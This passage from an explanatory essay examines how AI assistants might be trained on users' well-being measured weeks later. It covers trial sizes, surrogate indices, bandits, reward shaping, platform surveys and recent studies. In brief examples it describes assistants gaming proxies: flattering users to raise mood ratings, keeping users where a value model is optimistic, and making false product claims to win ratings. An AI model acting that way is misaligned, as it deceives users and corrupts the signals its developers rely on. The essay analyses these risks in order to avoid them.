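| 0.00005 SD | One reply out of 1,000 | 6 billion |

These figures include only people who answer the final survey. If one user in ten answers, testing an update that raises well-being by 0.01 SD requires about 1.6 million users per group.

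The last row assumes that someone receives 1,000 replies with a total effect of 0.05 SD, and that each reply contributes equally. Each reply then has an effect of 0.00005 SD, and detecting it would take two groups of about 6 billion people, more than the world's population. Real effects are probably less even, since one reply during a crisis may matter more than hundreds about recipes, but nobody knows in advance which one. Comparing two versions of an assistant that differ in all 1,000 replies takes only 6,280 people per group, because dividing an effect by 1,000 multiplies the required sample by 1,000², or one million. Trials can therefore show which version is better for people, but estimating how much each reply contributed requires other methods.

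Surveying people before the trial reduces the number of participants needed. Much of the variation in final scores comes from differences that existed at the start, and researchers can subtract the part that the first answers predict. If the correlation between first and final answers is ρ, the required sample shrinks to 1 − ρ² of its original size. Researchers found a correlation of 0.67 for a single question asked six weeks apart. At that correlation, the sample shrinks to 55%, from 1,570 people to about 865, or from 157,000 to about 86,500. Subtracting each person's first score from their last works less well. It multiplies the required sample by 2(1 − ρ), which is 66% here, and increases the required sample if the correlation is below 0.5.

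Having the same people try both versions can reduce the number of users needed even further. Each user spends one period with version A and another with version B, in random order, so lasting differences between users cancel out. In the earlier example, where answers had an SD of 2 points and an error variance of 1.2, the difference between a user's two answers has an error variance of 2.4. Detecting an effect of 0.2 points (0.1 SD) then takes about 470 users in total instead of 3,140. This assumes nothing else in users' lives changes between the two answers, so the real number would be higher.

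Switching a single user between the two versions enough times could in principle reveal the average effect on that user, which no single comparison can. With the same figures, the user would need about 470 weeks on each version, or 18 years in all, and both versions would be obsolete long before then.

Switching also works only if the effect of one version ends before the next period begins. It suits momentary mood, which may respond to today's conversation and return to normal tomorrow. It suits loneliness less well, because the 14-day group in the ChatGPT trial was still less lonely two weeks after the break ended. If version A teaches someone to handle conflict, they will still know how during their weeks with version B, so some of A's benefit will be counted as B's.

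### Other AI systems and other people

Many people use several AI systems, which weakens any comparison between versions of one. If participants get half of their advice elsewhere and the effect halves as a result, the trial needs four times as many people to detect it. Akbulut and colleagues found that their results held when they adjusted for outside AI use. But adjusting for it can introduce errors, because people may turn to a competitor when their assigned assistant disappoints them, which would make outside use partly a result of the version they received.

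Attribution can also fail when more than one system would have been enough to produce the benefit. Suppose two assistants both advise a user to see a doctor about a symptom, and the user would have gone on the advice of either one. Removing only one assistant changes nothing, so by the definition above each has an effect of zero, although together they may have saved the user's life. No trial can settle how much credit each company deserves in this case, because that is a matter of convention.

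An AI system can also affect people who don't use it. *Living with AI Companions* points out that when users give a chatbot the time and attention they used to give to friends, partners or relatives, those people also lose company and support. In the ChatGPT trial, the people whom participants asked for help may have enjoyed being asked or found it a nuisance, but the trial surveyed only the participants.

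Ordinary random assignment can entirely miss effects that spread from one user to another. Suppose a new version lowers each user's well-being by 0.10 SD and their partner's by 0.05 SD, and every partner also uses the product. If a trial randomly gives half of all users the new version, about half of the partners in each group will have it too. Both groups then lose the same amount on average through their partners, so the measured difference between them is 0.10 SD. Once everyone has the new version, each person loses 0.15 SD.

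Assigning whole households, schools or towns to one version captures effects within those groups. It requires more people, because members of a household tend to have similar lives and add less information than strangers do. With three people per household and a correlation of 0.3 between their scores, the sample has to be 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.3 = 1.6 times as large, or about 2,500 people per version for an effect of 0.1 SD. People also have friends and coworkers in other households, so some of the effect would still reach people assigned to the other version.

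### Effects that wait for a crisis

Much of an assistant's influence on well-being may depend on what else happens in the user's life. A franker version might make a large difference after someone loses their job but none in an ordinary month. If 2% of users lose a job during the trial and the franker version leaves them 0.5 SD better off, the average effect is 0.01 SD, which takes 157,000 people per group to detect. Comparing only those who lost a job would take 63 per group, but to find them the developer would still have to follow about 3,140 people in each group and ask everyone about job losses.

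That shortcut is safe only for events that the assistant can't influence, such as a factory closure. It would fail for the user who keeps asking about a partner. A franker version of the assistant may lead some users to end bad relationships that would otherwise have continued, so the users who broke up in one group would no longer be comparable with those in the other. A developer who compared only these users could conclude that one version helps people recover better, when it had only changed who broke up.

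## How can a survey answered weeks later become a training signal?

Trials can show which version of an assistant leaves people better off, but a training run has to adjust individual replies. Suppose an assistant has a million users, who each receive 1,000 replies over three months. If one user in ten answers the survey at the end, the developer has 100,000 scores for a billion replies, the earliest of which are three months old. To train on those scores, the developer has to divide each one among the replies that may have contributed to it, a problem researchers call credit assignment.

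The crudest solution is to give every reply the final well-being score of the user who received it. This favours good replies, because they appear slightly more often in the histories of people who end up well. But if two versions of the system differ by 0.05 SD in their users' average score and each serves half of the users, the version explains only about 0.06% of the variation in scores. Nearly all the rest comes from luck and circumstance, so a recipe could receive a high reward because the person who asked for it was promoted. Anderson and colleagues warn that as feedback becomes sparser and noisier, training drifts towards whatever signal is plentiful. Developers therefore need either a good prediction of the late score or a way to learn from fewer, larger comparisons.

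### Predicting the missing answers

Companies already train models to predict how users would rate individual posts. A developer could do the same with an outcome survey:

1. Send the survey to a random sample of users and collect the answers.
2. Train a model to predict those answers from records that exist for everyone, such as conversations, usage and any earlier survey.
3. Run the model on all users and use its predictions as the reward.

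The result is a reward model like the one in RLHF, except that it predicts a life-satisfaction score instead of a rating. Once trained, it can score any conversation immediately.

The predictions will be right on average only if users who ignored the survey are doing about as well as users with similar records who answered it. This won't be true if struggling users reply less often than other users with the same records. A developer could test for this by paying a few hundred randomly chosen users enough that nearly all of them answer, then comparing their answers with the predictions.

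A harder problem is that a model can predict the survey well and still be useless as a reward. If a user's first answer correlates with their last at 0.67, the first answer alone explains 45% of the variation in the last. A model that used only the first answer would look accurate on new users, but it would give every reply to the same user the same reward. The developer can train only on the 0.06% of the variation that depends on the assistant's version, and capturing that would barely improve the model's accuracy.

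The model may learn nothing better from the conversations. Language models that read adolescents' private messages could hardly predict how supported those adolescents felt. The models' predictions of life satisfaction clustered around the average, and predictions like that give little reward for helping the least satisfied people.

### The surrogate index

Economists and medical researchers have long dealt with late outcomes by measuring something earlier that predicts them. Cancer trials, for instance, use tumour size as a surrogate for survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome.

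Let M stand for a user's early measurements, such as mood and hours spent with friends after two weeks, X for what the developer knew before the user started, and S for the survey score at three months. The developer takes past users with complete records and estimates

index(m, x) = E[ S | M = m, X = x ]

This is the average late score of past users with early measurements m and background x. The developer then randomly assigns new users to version A or B, waits two weeks, computes the index for each user and estimates

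effect of B at three months = average index under B − average index under A

If the index is a weighted sum, the estimate is the sum of each early effect times its weight. With weights of 0.01 SD per point of mood and 0.05 SD per hour with friends, a version that adds 2 points and 1 hour should raise the late score by 0.07 SD.

Random assignment makes the early effects trustworthy, but the step from early to late depends on two further conditions.

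**Surrogacy** requires that the version affect the late score only through the early measurements. Once the developer knows a user's M and X, learning which version the user had should not change the expected score. An assistant that teaches someone to handle conflict would break this condition if the skill raised the late score but made no difference to mood or social life in the first two weeks. A hidden common cause can also break it. If a secure job improves both early mood and later well-being, mood will predict the late score without having produced it.

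**Comparability** requires new users to have the same average late score as the past users who supplied the data, given the same early measurements and background.

Athey and colleagues prove that the conditions can't be tested with data of this kind, because no one in the data has both a known version and a known late outcome. Testing them requires at least one trial that ran long enough to measure the late outcome.

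They found such a trial in GAIN, a job-training programme for welfare recipients in California. In Riverside, random assignment to the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers hid the later Riverside outcomes, fitted an index to data on 13,725 people from three other places, and tried to estimate the nine-year effect from early data. The index gave 6.1 points using the first 18 months of data, but only 1.1 using the first three. When they instead assumed that the effect in the first 18 months would continue, they got 11.7 points, nearly twice the actual effect, because the programme's benefit faded.

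The method can also help companies decide whom to target. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), optimising for revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the existing policy, but a surrogate index's estimates of 18-month effects soon matched the actual effects. However, early employment and revenue are parts of the long-run totals they predict, while two weeks of good mood are not part of a life-satisfaction score at three months.

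### A mood gain that predicted too much

Suppose a developer finds that across users, 10 extra points of mood after a chat go with 0.4 SD of later well-being. Each point is then worth 0.04 SD. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, warm chatbots raised mood by 2.53 points more than cold ones, so an index based on mood would predict

2.53 × 0.04 = 0.10 SD

The trial found a difference in emotional health of 0.00 SD and was precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.10 SD or more. The 0.4 is invented, but any strong correlation would have led to the same mistake.

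A user's cheerfulness in a chat can predict their well-being score a month later, because people with secure jobs, good health and close friends tend to be more cheerful when they chat and also tend to be doing well a month later. But cheering up a user won't necessarily raise their score, since a warmer chatbot changes their mood without changing their job, health or friendships.

Training makes this error worse, because it seeks out the replies for which the predictor gives the highest score. Imagine two replies to the user who keeps asking about a partner:

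| Reply | Effect on mood | Predicted later effect | True later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | +5 points | +0.20 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Frank | −2 points | −0.08 SD | +0.05 SD |

The predictor ranks them in the wrong order, so every training step would make the frank reply rarer. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change improves the early measurement but worsens the late outcome. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) gives the example of a change that increases short-term engagement but lowers retention. It explains that hidden common causes can produce the paradox even when every effect passes through the early measurements.

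Adding measurements to the index can help. Athey and colleagues imagine an index fitted to informative adverts, where many people who click go on to buy. A clickbait advert gets clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index based on clicks alone would overrate it. Time spent on the seller's website would partly distinguish these people from likely buyers. Similarly, a developer could measure sleep, contact with friends and progress towards a goal as well as mood. But if users with secure jobs do better on all of these, job security remains a hidden cause.

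### Learning the weights from experiments

To learn what a mood gain is worth, a developer needs cases in which the assistant caused the gain. Past trials provide them. Instead of comparing cheerful users with gloomy ones, the developer compares trials that raised mood with trials that didn't. Here are four imaginary trials:

| Change to the assistant | Effect on mood | Effect on weekly hours with friends | Effect on well-being at three months |
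|---|---|---|---|
| Warmer tone | +2.5 points | 0 | 0.00 SD |
| Shorter replies | −1 point | 0 | 0.00 SD |
| Suggests contacting a friend | 0 | +1 | +0.05 SD |
| Franker about relationships | −2 points | +2 | +0.10 SD |

The weights that fit all four trials are zero for mood and 0.05 SD for each hour with friends. Secure jobs no longer distort the comparison, because each trial assigned people at random.

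Real trials rarely measure effects this small precisely, and chance differences between groups can reintroduce the old correlation. If one group happens to include more people with secure jobs, it will show both a better mood and higher well-being later. Suppose mood has no real effect on later well-being, and that chance and genuine effects contribute equally to the mood differences between groups. A simple regression across trials would then keep half of the false slope and predict a 0.05 SD gain in later well-being for the warm chatbot.

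*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes several remedies. One is to split each trial's users at random and measure the early effect in one half and the late effect in the other. A chance surplus of users with secure jobs in the first half then does not make one more likely in the second. This removes the false slope, although noise in the early effects still pulls any real slope towards zero. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) develops related methods for trials that each have only a small effect.

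Their paper draws on a day-long workshop with 26 experts, mostly from online platforms, who broadly agreed that weights from experiments are preferable. But fitting weights from trials alone requires at least as many long trials as the index has measurements, and few companies have enough. The trials they do have are also skewed, because teams stop tests with bad early results and so seldom learn the long-run effects of those changes.

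Workshop participants also agreed that changes which look good in the short run seldom turn out badly in the long run. According to Sigerson and colleagues, Netflix teams would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months in 95% of 200 tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) concludes that running more, shorter tests is generally worth the loss of reliability. Participants found it hard to do better than measuring the long-term outcome early. For well-being, that would mean asking the life-satisfaction question at two weeks as well as at three months.

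Those results concern business outcomes such as retention, and the known exceptions are worryingly similar to the case of the frank reply. Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals are more common when a platform changes how it treats the quality of its content. In two such cases, a two-week test would have favoured clickbait and "trashy" videos. Facebook removed several quality signals, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, those users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube made trashy videos less prominent, watch time fell by 0.5% after three weeks but overtook that of the comparison group by three months.

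### Why the predictor goes out of date

Weights estimated from experiments reflect the assistants tested in them and may not fit a new version. Suppose that under the old version, a mood rating of 70 usually meant that the user was having a good week. A new version flatters users, which raises the rating of someone having an ordinary week from 65 to 70. A rating of 70 is now a weaker sign that the user will be doing well later, so the comparability condition no longer holds, and the old index overstates how well the new version's users will be doing.

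In Athey and colleagues' formula, this error depends on how far the old and new relationships differ and how much the new version shifts the early measurements. A small update that barely changes mood can safely use an old index. Training is riskier because it pushes up whichever measurements carry weight in the index. For example, one workshop participant suggested that if people who return on day seven tend to stay for months, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-seven visits would rise, but they would probably no longer predict who stays.

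The developer therefore has to refit the predictor with surveys from users of the new version, and those surveys take three months to arrive. If a new version comes out every month, the latest complete surveys are about an assistant three releases old. Continuous surveys of a random sample would at least keep new data coming in. The drift penalty in RLHF could also help by keeping the assistant close to versions whose outcomes the developer has already measured.

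### Updating beliefs as evidence arrives

A surrogate index uses only the early measurements. Another approach is to make an estimate from early evidence and correct it as later evidence comes in. McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023) developed an algorithm that does this for podcast recommendations on Spotify in *Impatient Bandits*, and Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) extended it in a second *Impatient Bandits* paper.

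A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses from a set of options and learns the result only for the option it chose. It has to try uncertain options often enough to find good ones, without wasting too many choices on bad ones. At Spotify the options were newly released shows, and the reward was the number of days on which a user listened during the 60 days after discovering the show. Waiting for that number would mean recommending new shows blindly for two months. The algorithm instead works as follows:

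1. It uses the complete 60-day histories of older shows to estimate how listening usually develops, including how strongly one day's listening predicts another's.
2. It gives each new show a starting belief, which is a bell curve around the usual pattern.
3. Each day it updates that belief with everything that has arrived, whether a user discovered the show yesterday or seven weeks ago.
4. For each recommendation it draws one plausible 60-day pattern per show from its beliefs and picks the show with the highest total. Shows with uncertain prospects sometimes win the draw, so the algorithm keeps testing them.

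Zhang and colleagues fitted the starting beliefs to Spotify data and found that predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations with 200 shows, they compared the algorithm that used partial evidence with one that waited for the full 60-day reward and one that optimised for whether the user came back the next day. The waiting and next-day algorithms did about equally badly until day 60, after which only the waiting one improved. The algorithm that used partial evidence did almost as well as an imaginary one that received each 60-day result immediately. Spotify later tested a simplified form on real listeners and adopted it.

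The researchers also derived an upper limit on how much reward the algorithm loses by not always choosing the best option. Using early evidence multiplies that limit by e^(−V), where V measures how much the early evidence reveals about the final reward. The limit falls by about half when V is 0.7, but it doesn't change when V is 0, so the algorithm might as well wait for the final reward.

For well-being, V would probably be much lower. Suppose past versions of an assistant had three-month effects that varied by about 0.05 SD around zero, and their two-week effects varied by the same amount and had a correlation of 0.6 with the three-month effects. The developer tests a new version on 800 people per group, and at two weeks it appears to raise well-being by 0.10 SD. The best estimate of its three-month effect is then 0.03 SD, which favours the new version, but the uncertainty has shrunk only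 from 0.05 to 0.045 SD.

The algorithm also relies on new options behaving like old ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted starting beliefs with uninformative ones, the algorithm did no better than waiting. Bandits also suit a limited set of options that can each be tried by many people. An assistant writes a new reply every time, so the options would have to be broader, such as five levels of warmth. Using a bandit this way would mean fewer users spend three months with a version that already looks harmful.

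### Dividing the reward within a history

A value model predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation or a user's history so far. Anderson and colleagues suggest using such predictions to fill the long gaps between real outcomes. The developer trains the model on histories that end in a survey score, cutting each one off at different points. Changes in the prediction after each reply then show which replies seem to have mattered.

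Simply adding up the predictions would be dangerous. An assistant could earn more by keeping the user at a stage where the model is optimistic than by bringing about a good result. Anderson and colleagues therefore point to potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It rewards only changes in the prediction. If Φ(h) is the predicted final score after history h, and a reply leads to the longer history h′, the additional reward is

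F(h, h′) = γΦ(h′) − Φ(h)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. With γ = 1, the extra reward is the change in the prediction. The real survey score arrives at the end, and the potential after that point is zero, so the reward at the last step is the survey score minus the last prediction.

In the table, the value model is too optimistic about comforting replies to the user with the unreliable partner.

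| | Start | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 12 | Survey | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank: prediction or score | 6.5 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 7 | |
| Frank: reward | | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.2 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Comforting: prediction or score | 6.5 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.5 | 6 | |
| Comforting: reward | | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

The comforting replies gain 1 point by week 12, then lose more than that when the survey results come in. The frank replies finish 1 point ahead, which equals the difference between the two survey scores.

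This works for any predictor. Across a whole history, every prediction after the first is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the survey score minus the first prediction. That prediction is made before the assistant has said anything, so it is the same for every policy. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected total by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. The same cancellation works when γ is below 1. A good value model speeds up learning and a bad one slows it down, but neither changes the goal.

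The proof assumes that the real score always arrives, but most users never answer the survey. If the developer leaves out the last step for those users, the comforting replies in the table keep their 1.0 and the frank ones get only 0.5. Treating the last prediction as the missing answer has the same effect. Training only on complete histories is the safe choice, but it again leaves few rewards, all from the kinds of people who answer surveys.

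The guarantee also applies to the best policy, which a training run may never reach. A run that stops early could still reflect the value model's mistakes. Training episodes would last three months instead of one reply, and nobody can replay a real user's three months with a different reply in week four. Anderson and colleagues add that shaping helps with credit assignment but not with choosing the objective. If the survey measures the wrong thing, shaping will preserve that error.

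### Comparing whole conversations or whole versions

Developers can also avoid dividing the reward. Anderson and colleagues propose comparing whole trajectories instead of single replies, for example by preferring conversations that end in less regret to ones where the user says "I wish I'd seen it sooner". A developer would pair users who began in similar situations, check which one was doing better at the follow-up, and train the assistant to behave more like it did in that user's conversations.

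Apart from what the assistant said, the two users must differ only by chance, and chance differences are large. If one way of responding improves well-being by 0.1 standard deviations, a user who received it will score higher than a user who didn't in about 53% of random pairs, so almost half of the labels would favour the worse conversation. Matching users closely or measuring a narrower outcome, such as regret about one decision, would make the labels somewhat less noisy. But if the developer picks pairs from ordinary records instead of randomising the replies, hidden differences between users can also bias the labels. For example, people who invite frank answers may already be coping better, which would make frank answers look more helpful than they are.

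Comparing whole versions averages this noise away. The developer randomly assigns thousands of people to each version and keeps the one with the better average. This method needs no predictor, and it captures skills, habits and other slow effects as long as they show up in the survey by three months. But each trial gives only one result for all the differences between the versions combined. With a million completed surveys, a developer could run about 318 comparisons that can detect a difference of 0.1 SD, or only three that can detect 0.01 SD. That might be enough to set the level of warmth or choose among a few sets of instructions, but three results aren't enough to work out how to change the billions of adjustable numbers in a language model.

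| Method | Data it needs | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting missing answers | Surveys from a sample, plus records for everyone | None once trained, but months for each refit | Learns who is doing well, not what helped them |
| Surrogate index | Early and late measurements, preferably from many long trials | Days or weeks, plus months for each refit | Misses effects that bypass the early measurements |
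| Bandit with partial evidence | Complete histories for similar past options | Starts within days and improves until the final outcome | Needs a short list of options and informative early signals |
| Value model with shaping | Complete histories that end in a survey | Some reward after each reply, the rest after months | Loses its guarantee when the final answer is missing |
| Comparing conversations | Outcomes for pairs of similar users | The full three months | Labels are close to coin tosses |
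| Comparing versions | Thousands of randomly assigned users per version | The full three months | Gives no information about single replies |

A developer can use the same surveys for several of these methods. Each three-month comparison of versions also provides another trial for fitting a surrogate index and complete histories for training a value model. With even two or three such trials, a developer could discover that a predictor ranks the wrong version higher. Sigerson and colleagues, whose workshop was largely about how to avoid long experiments, concluded that there is no substitute for a well-run long experiment.

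## Has any system been trained this way?

No developer appears to have published results from a system trained on how its users were doing weeks or months later. The closest are health apps that learn from a measured result, such as how far the user walks. Recommender systems come next. They learn from surveys about posts and videos, and their operators have sometimes checked the effect on well-being. Language models are furthest away, because researchers have trained them on simulated users and written descriptions of good behaviour.

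### Prompts to walk

HeartSteps is a research app that encourages people to be more active. Up to five times a day it decides whether to send a suggestion, such as a short walk, and a wristband counts the steps that follow. A later version uses reinforcement learning, and the reward for each decision depends on how many steps the user takes in the next 30 minutes. The algorithm learns when a suggestion is likely to work for that person.

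This is a small version of the full proposal, since the reward comes from something that happens in the user's life rather than from their opinion of the app. It works because a prompt to walk can noticeably change how much someone walks, and because little else can happen in half an hour to affect that.

A system that decides five times a day whether to send a suggestion makes 450 decisions per person in three months, each with its own result. If a suggestion raises the number of steps taken in the next half hour by 0.15 SD, detecting that effect takes about 700 decisions with a suggestion and 700 without one. Four people could supply these in three months if the decisions are roughly independent, although the result would apply only to those four. A life-satisfaction survey at three months would need about 700 people in each group to detect an effect of the same size, and few assistants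 are likely to have an effect that large.

An app could treat mood the way HeartSteps treats step counts, by making a suggestion and asking an hour later how the user feels. But a suggestion that improves someone's mood for an hour may not make them feel better over a month, as Kirk and colleagues found with warm chatbots. For someone inactive, walking more is probably worthwhile in itself, so a step count is a reasonable reward even if life satisfaction never changes. A similarly quick measure is harder to find for relationship advice. HeartSteps also chooses only whether to send a suggestion, while an assistant can write an almost unlimited number of replies.

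### Surveys inside recommender systems

Recommender systems already learn from survey answers on a large scale. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a workshop with 18 participants, including staff from seven major platforms. Five of the seven were using models that predict how users would answer questions about individual items, such as whether a post was worth their time.

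In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking videos for clicks alone and began to count watch time as well. It later surveyed samples of users about particular videos and trained a model to predict how everyone else would answer. By 2019 it was using those predictions in its ranking. One version of the survey offered answers from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with only one negative option. Workshop participants said that people rarely choose anything but 4 or 5 on an ordinary five-point scale, so a scale with more positive options distinguishes better between videos.

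The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model explains about 4% of the variation. The choice of question also matters, since "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" can produce quite different results. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the second question because its answers matched other measures of misinformation. A developer who trains on well-being will also have to choose a questionnaire, and could be tempted to pick the one that supports a decision it has already made.

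Platforms do ask about users' lives as well as about posts, but they use the answers differently. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a company can try to maximise a measure:

- the formula that ranks posts
- tests of one or two weeks that decide whether to launch a feature
- comparisons over 6 to 12 months with users who did not receive the new features
- targets for a team or the whole company

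The ranking formula uses predicted answers about individual posts. Staff mostly use answers about a user's satisfaction or well-being in the tests and the longer comparisons, to judge changes that engineers have already built. But an internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

Platforms have had more success with specific experiences. Meta regularly asked Facebook and Instagram users whether they had come across bullying, nudity, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. In 2020, an Instagram experiment found that recent changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, though no less common. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it difficult to raise general well-being. As with HeartSteps, outcomes that the product directly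 affects are easier to improve.

### Facebook's 2018 change

Facebook's change to "meaningful social interactions" is probably the closest a large platform has come to redesigning its ranking for well-being and checking whether it worked. The new ranking favoured posts that were predicted to start interactions between people, such as comments among friends. The system therefore still maximised engagement, but of a kind the company hoped was good for its users.

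Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook document, since made public, that describes a 2018 survey of 100,000 people. The survey found no difference in general well-being between users who had the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In a related test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with the product rose by 0.5%.

The survey was large enough for this to be informative. It could reliably detect a difference of about 0.018 SD if the two groups were equal in size, or about 0.04 SD if only 5,000 of the 100,000 were in the comparison group. Either way, Facebook would probably have noticed an improvement as large as the 0.060 SD that Allcott and colleagues measured when people left the platform.

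The result is evidence against using interactions as a proxy for well-being. It is weaker evidence about rewarding well-being itself, because Facebook did not train the ranking on the survey answers. A system trained on those answers might have learned which kinds of comment help people and which upset them, whereas the 2018 formula could reward an argument between relatives because it counted as interaction.

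In a later Instagram study with a similar outcome, hiding like counts reduced reports of negative social comparison by 2% but did not change general well-being. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that changes to ranking typically shift well-being and other broad outcomes by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They warn that this does not prove platforms have no effect on people's lives. Publishers adapt their content to the ranking, and users in both the treatment and control groups see that content, so comparing the groups misses its effect.

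A 2024 paper listed topics with little public information, either because companies had published little or because nobody had run the experiments. One of these topics was the use of surveys about users' lives to steer ranking.

### Re-ranking three platforms for six months

The largest public test since then came mostly from university researchers working without the platforms' cooperation. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, recruited 9,386 American adults who used Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer. Each participant installed a browser extension that intercepted posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the participant saw them. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, spanning a presidential election.

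The researchers randomly assigned people to the platform's normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. They selected three of these through a competition and chose the other two themselves. Participants answered surveys when they joined, before the election, and before the inauguration in January. The well-being questionnaire asked how often in the past two weeks they had felt, for example, "calm and relaxed" or "active and vigorous".

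The table gives effects in standard deviations. Hostility is the gap between how people feel about their own party and how they feel about the other one. The experience score combines answers to questions about useful information, meaningful connections and upsetting or harmful content on the platforms, with higher scores being better. An asterisk marks results that were statistically significant at the usual threshold.

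| Alternative ranking | Hostility | Experience | Well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves up posts that show compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 |
| Does the same and moves down insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 |
| Swaps in political posts that challenge stereotypes of either party | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 |
| Swaps in political posts that both parties should find valuable | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 |
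| Adds news from 95 credible outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 |
| All five together | −0.027* | −0.038* | −0.003 |

For all five together, the 95% interval for well-being runs from about −0.040 to 0.034 SD. A benefit as large as the one from leaving Facebook is therefore very unlikely, at least for the average participant.

Four of the rankings aimed to reduce hostility between parties, and the fifth aimed to improve knowledge of the news. Language models and other classifiers scored the posts by criteria that the researchers had set. No ranking learned from the participants' survey answers, so the study did not test training on well-being. The researchers measured well-being partly to find out whether it would change along with the other outcomes. It did not, so developers can't assume that content experts consider healthier will make people feel better.

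The intervention was also limited because the extension didn't work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and participants spent only around ten minutes a day on the three sites in the browser. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects on hostility if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because creators would change what they post. The effects on well-being might also be larger, but the experiment provides no evidence for this.

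The results in the table show that the choice of reward affects which ranking a system would keep. The ranking that added news reduced hostility the most but also worsened people's experience the most. A system trained to reduce hostility would keep it, one trained on reported experience would drop it, and for one trained on well-being there would be no clear reason to do either. A system trained on engagement would favor the rankings on X but not on Facebook, because together they increased time on X by roughly 11% and reduced time on Facebook by roughly 7%.

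The experiment also suggests that going further would be expensive for outsiders. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, and 3,739 participants answered the final survey. They also placed one question a week in people's feeds but found no significant effects, possibly because few people replied. A training run would need fresh answers each time the ranking changed. Platforms are much better placed to try this because they can reach millions of users cheaply.

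### Simulated consequences and simulated feelings

Two methods from 2025 avoid the long wait for outcomes by simulating them. In one of them, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), a rater judges an answer after seeing a simulated account of what happened when someone followed its advice. Raters in ordinary RLHF have to guess where the advice will lead.

Suppose a shopping assistant wrongly tells a customer that a television has a particular feature. The answer may get a high rating at first because the customer is pleased to have found what seems to be the right television. Under RLHS, the rater learns that the customer took the television home and discovered that the feature was missing, so the assistant loses reward for the false claim.

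This helps with the problem that a preference is partly a prediction. It works best when the simulator has the information needed to work out the consequences, such as the television's specifications. For the user who keeps asking about a partner, the simulator would have to fill in whether the partner is losing interest or has a demanding job, and how the partner would respond to a frank conversation. If frank conversations usually go well in the simulation, the assistant will learn to recommend them, whether or not they usually go well in real life.

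RLVER, the other method, trains a model in conversation with a simulated user who has an emotional state. The simulator updates an emotion score during the conversation, and the final score becomes the reward. This looks more like training on well-being, since the reward describes how the user feels instead of what they think of the reply. But the user is simulated by another language model, and the score describes a feeling at the end of a chat, which may soon fade.

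A simulation can produce millions of outcomes in the time a survey takes to produce one. Developers could use simulated outcomes to build a first version, then follow real users to check the simulator's predictions. Neither project did this check for well-being over weeks or months.

### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has tried rewarding good behaviour without simulating its results. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, June 2026) describes training a model to show 15 "beneficial traits", including truthfulness, willingness to accept correction, and attention to the user's real state and constraints. One trait, "option-preserving patience", involves resisting short-term gains by considering delayed effects, which is close to what advocates of well-being training want.

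The researchers gave a language model a description of a trait and of a setting, such as health, education or law, and had it write a difficult conversation. Each conversation came with criteria for a good reply, and replies that met them earned more reward. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data, and OpenAI's standard mix made up the other 95%. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard mix alone.

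In one example, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, says they don't need a doctor, and asks only for calm films to watch while home alone. The baseline model suggests some films. The trained model warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, urges the user to speak to a doctor or pharmacist, and then suggests films. The user might well prefer the baseline model's reply, but the trained model's could prevent a medical emergency.

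A rubric suits this case because doctors already know the danger. Experts know much less about which reply will help someone with an unreliable partner, so a rubric for that conversation would involve more guesswork.

The trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, and its scores averaged 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant. The topics included honesty, safety, cheating on coding tasks, and health advice. The model did not get worse at science questions, mathematics or programming.

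To find out what had caused the improvement, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Another version, trained without any health or science conversations, still gave better health advice. A small amount of carefully chosen reward can therefore affect behaviour well beyond the training examples. This would matter for a well-being reward because surveys will always be scarce.

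All of these results concern the model's replies, including those from the 16 evaluations that drew on real use of OpenAI's products. The trained model did better on 14 of those 16, but graders judged only its replies and did not assess what happened to anyone afterwards.

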